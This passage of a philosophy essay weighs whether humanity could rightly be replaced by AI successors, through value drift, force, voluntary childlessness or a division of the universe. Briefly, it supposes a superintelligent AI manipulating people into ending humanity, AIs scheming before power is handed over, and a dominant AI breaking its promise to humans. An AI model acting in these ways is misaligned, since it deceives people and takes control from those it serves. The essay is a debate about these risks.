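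Panickssery's test combines descent with endorsement, and either can occur without the other. Our ape ancestors could not have endorsed *Homo sapiens*, so our own evolution passes only the descent half. Derek Shiller's proposal could pass only the endorsement half, if each generation freely chose to have fewer children and build more artificial minds. The llamas pass neither half, since they sterilise the chimps without asking and do not descend from them.

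Also, even if each generation endorses the next, the first may not endorse the last. Suppose each generation cares 1 per cent less about art than its parents did, and the parents never mind such a small change. After a thousand generations, the love of art will have fallen to about 0.004 per cent of its original strength, which might appal the first generation. People could reach Future A in this way.

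Gradual change still has an advantage over sudden replacement, because each generation gets a chance to notice a mistake and stop. But going slowly will not help if nobody minds the mistake by the time it becomes large.

### Replacement by force

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines a murderous alien fleet and asks whether it is speciesist to want to stop it. He compares this to asking whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property override any question about who is more advanced, and that if the aliens want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not want to replace us by force.

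His answer explains why we may resist the fleet without relying on kinship or loyalty. It also implies that humans would be wrong to destroy a peaceful artificial civilisation for its resources. But the rights he lists belong to people who exist, and they do not include a right that future people be human. If the llamas had waited for the chimps to die out naturally, they would have violated nobody's rights.

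### A peaceful and voluntary ending

Suppose that over two centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children because they would rather help bring up artificial minds. The last humans die old and well cared for, and the artificial minds go on to live splendid lives.

The philosopher Émile Torres classifies views about extinction in a way that helps show who could object to replacement. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, a process, from being extinct, the state that follows. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if going extinct involves suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad because of what the world then lacks. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, though most oppose killing anyone to bring this about. Torres accepts a qualified equivalence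 view.

The classification mainly concerns a world where nobody takes our place. If successors follow us, people who hold further-loss views will disagree with one another because they care about different losses.

| View | Humans die out peacefully and nobody follows | Humans die out peacefully and excellent successors follow |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss of happy lives | Very bad | Possibly a great gain |
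| Further loss of art and unfinished projects | Bad | Depends on whether the successors continue them |
| Further loss of humanity itself | Bad | Still a loss, though other goods may outweigh it |
| Pro-extinctionist | An improvement | Depends on why humans should go |

Henry Sidgwick belongs in the second row. He saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Since he judged by happiness alone, he would have had no reason to call it a crime if still happier beings took our place. In the last row, someone who wants humans to die out because we damage nature might welcome gentler successors, while someone who thinks existence is mostly suffering would expect the successors to suffer too.

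Torres also notes that "human extinction" has several meanings. Some longtermists count any descendants of comparable moral status as human, even if they are not biological. Two people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction even if one is working to create the beings that the other wants to stop from replacing us.

We should be careful about calling the ending voluntary. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone to stop having children. If its arguments are good and it coerces nobody, someone with an equivalence view has no objection. But people might find it very hard to tell whether an AI so much cleverer than they are was reasoning with them or manipulating them.

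Free choices can also produce a result that hardly anyone wants. Suppose most people hope that humanity will continue, but each would rather leave raising children to others. Humanity could then die out, much as a fishery can collapse even though every fisherman wants fish to remain. No one would have violated anyone's rights, but people would have good reason to regret the outcome and to try to prevent it.

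Some people would probably also refuse to take part. If 99 per cent of today's population stopped having children, the remaining 1 per cent would still be about 80 million people, more than enough to continue the species. Replacement would be complete only if they all changed their minds or somebody stopped them. One of Panickssery's readers suggests that most humans might come to see having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child could expect a much worse life than an enhanced one. A majority that believed this might well ban the practice. So even a replacement that began peacefully could end in coercion, and Alexander's objection would then apply.

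If everyone agreed, a person who values humanity for its own sake could still call the result a loss, but could not easily say who had done wrong. The family who put down their suffering dog are in a similar position. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial reasons that will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict. In the imagined case, they would avoid this conflict because they no longer had the attachments. Someone alive today might think that losing those attachments was part of the loss.

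### Dividing the universe

People who want the human line to continue and people who want as much good as possible could both get most of what they want, because they need very different shares of future resources. Shulman and Bostrom, in their paper on digital minds, compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They think it may also be at least 90 per cent as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make such enormous wealth possible.

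Whether 0.01 per cent would be enough for humanity depends on the size of the total. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and 0.01 per cent of those is ten million. Humanity has so far needed only one, so ten million would be far more than enough to survive in comfort. But 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is only about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Connecticut, and eight billion people could not live there. The same percentage could therefore be generous after settlers had spread through the galaxy but fatal before they had left Earth.

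We can also compare the division with a winner-takes-all contest in which each side has an even chance of winning. Suppose each side values its best outcome at 100 and defeat at zero, so that the contest has an expected value of 50 for each. The division is worth 99.99 to the side that counts goods and, on Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, at least 90 to the human side. Both should therefore prefer to divide, even if fighting did no damage. The human side should prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were above 90 per cent, and the other side only if its chance were above 99.99 per cent.

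*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes dividing the universe by distance. Humans would keep the solar system and a big slice of other resources, while AIs that have reflected carefully on ethics would decide how to use the rest. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, would hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and after they had made good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. People who care little about the remote future would give up little that they want, since distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach.

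This arrangement would be a form of control successionism for most of the universe, but humans would go on living in their own part of it. It should therefore satisfy Panickssery, who wants human descendants, more than someone who wants humanity to remain in charge everywhere.

One of Panickssery's readers suggested giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years, and people with impartial, far-reaching ambitions everything from there to 45 billion. If matter is spread evenly, the near region is (1/45)³ of the whole, or about 0.001 per cent. Another reader put the outer limit closer to 10 billion light years, because we can reach only part of the universe we can observe. That would raise the near region's share to 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 0.01 per cent lies between these two estimates.

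Another reader called this an unfair trade, because people with ordinary values do not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of someone else's utopia. Such people could reasonably insist on making their own region safe before anyone built the minds that would settle the rest.

They would also need a reason to expect the other side to keep its promise once it controlled nearly all the resources. Hendrycks suggests that an AI that abandoned a weaker partner would lose the trust of other AIs, and that every leading AI will one day be obsolete and need protection itself. This might help, but Hendrycks admits that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent. Reputation would do little to deter a single AI that had no rivals and expected none.

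### When each side objects to the other's region

Dividing resources works best when each side mainly wants enough for its own purposes, and much less well when people care about what happens everywhere. One of Panickssery's readers gives the example of Bob, who wants to protect the Earth's ecosystems, and Bill, who wants to end the suffering of the animals in them. No amount of gold will make Bob accept the destruction of the ecosystems or Bill accept the animals' continued suffering. The reader adds that filling one part of the universe with vegans cannot compensate for filling another with factory farms.

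Humans might keep factory farms in their region, or raise children in communities that punish them for leaving the faith. The far region might contain minds in agony, or trillions of minds whose lives are barely worth living. Bentham's Bulldog expects people with ordinary values to accept many uses of distant space, but not giant torture chambers, and concedes that a world of barely happy minds might horrify most of them.

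A strict total utilitarian could still accept the division. Suppose the far region is at 100 and the human region, because of its farms, is at −50. If we weight each region by its share of resources, the overall level is 99.985, compared with 100 if the far region had everything. The suffering is terrible for those who endure it, but it barely changes the total. Someone who thinks we must never permit torture cannot accept the division on these grounds, because torture is still wrong when it is confined to 0.01 per cent of the universe.

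The sides could agree on some rules for both regions, such as a ban on torture. They would then have to agree on which minds can suffer, and the reader who described Bob and Bill doubts that people ever will, because the disagreement is partly about values. Extra resources could make the disagreement worse by letting each side create more of the minds whose treatment is in dispute. The rules would also be hard to enforce, because news of a violation a billion light years away would take at least a billion years to arrive.
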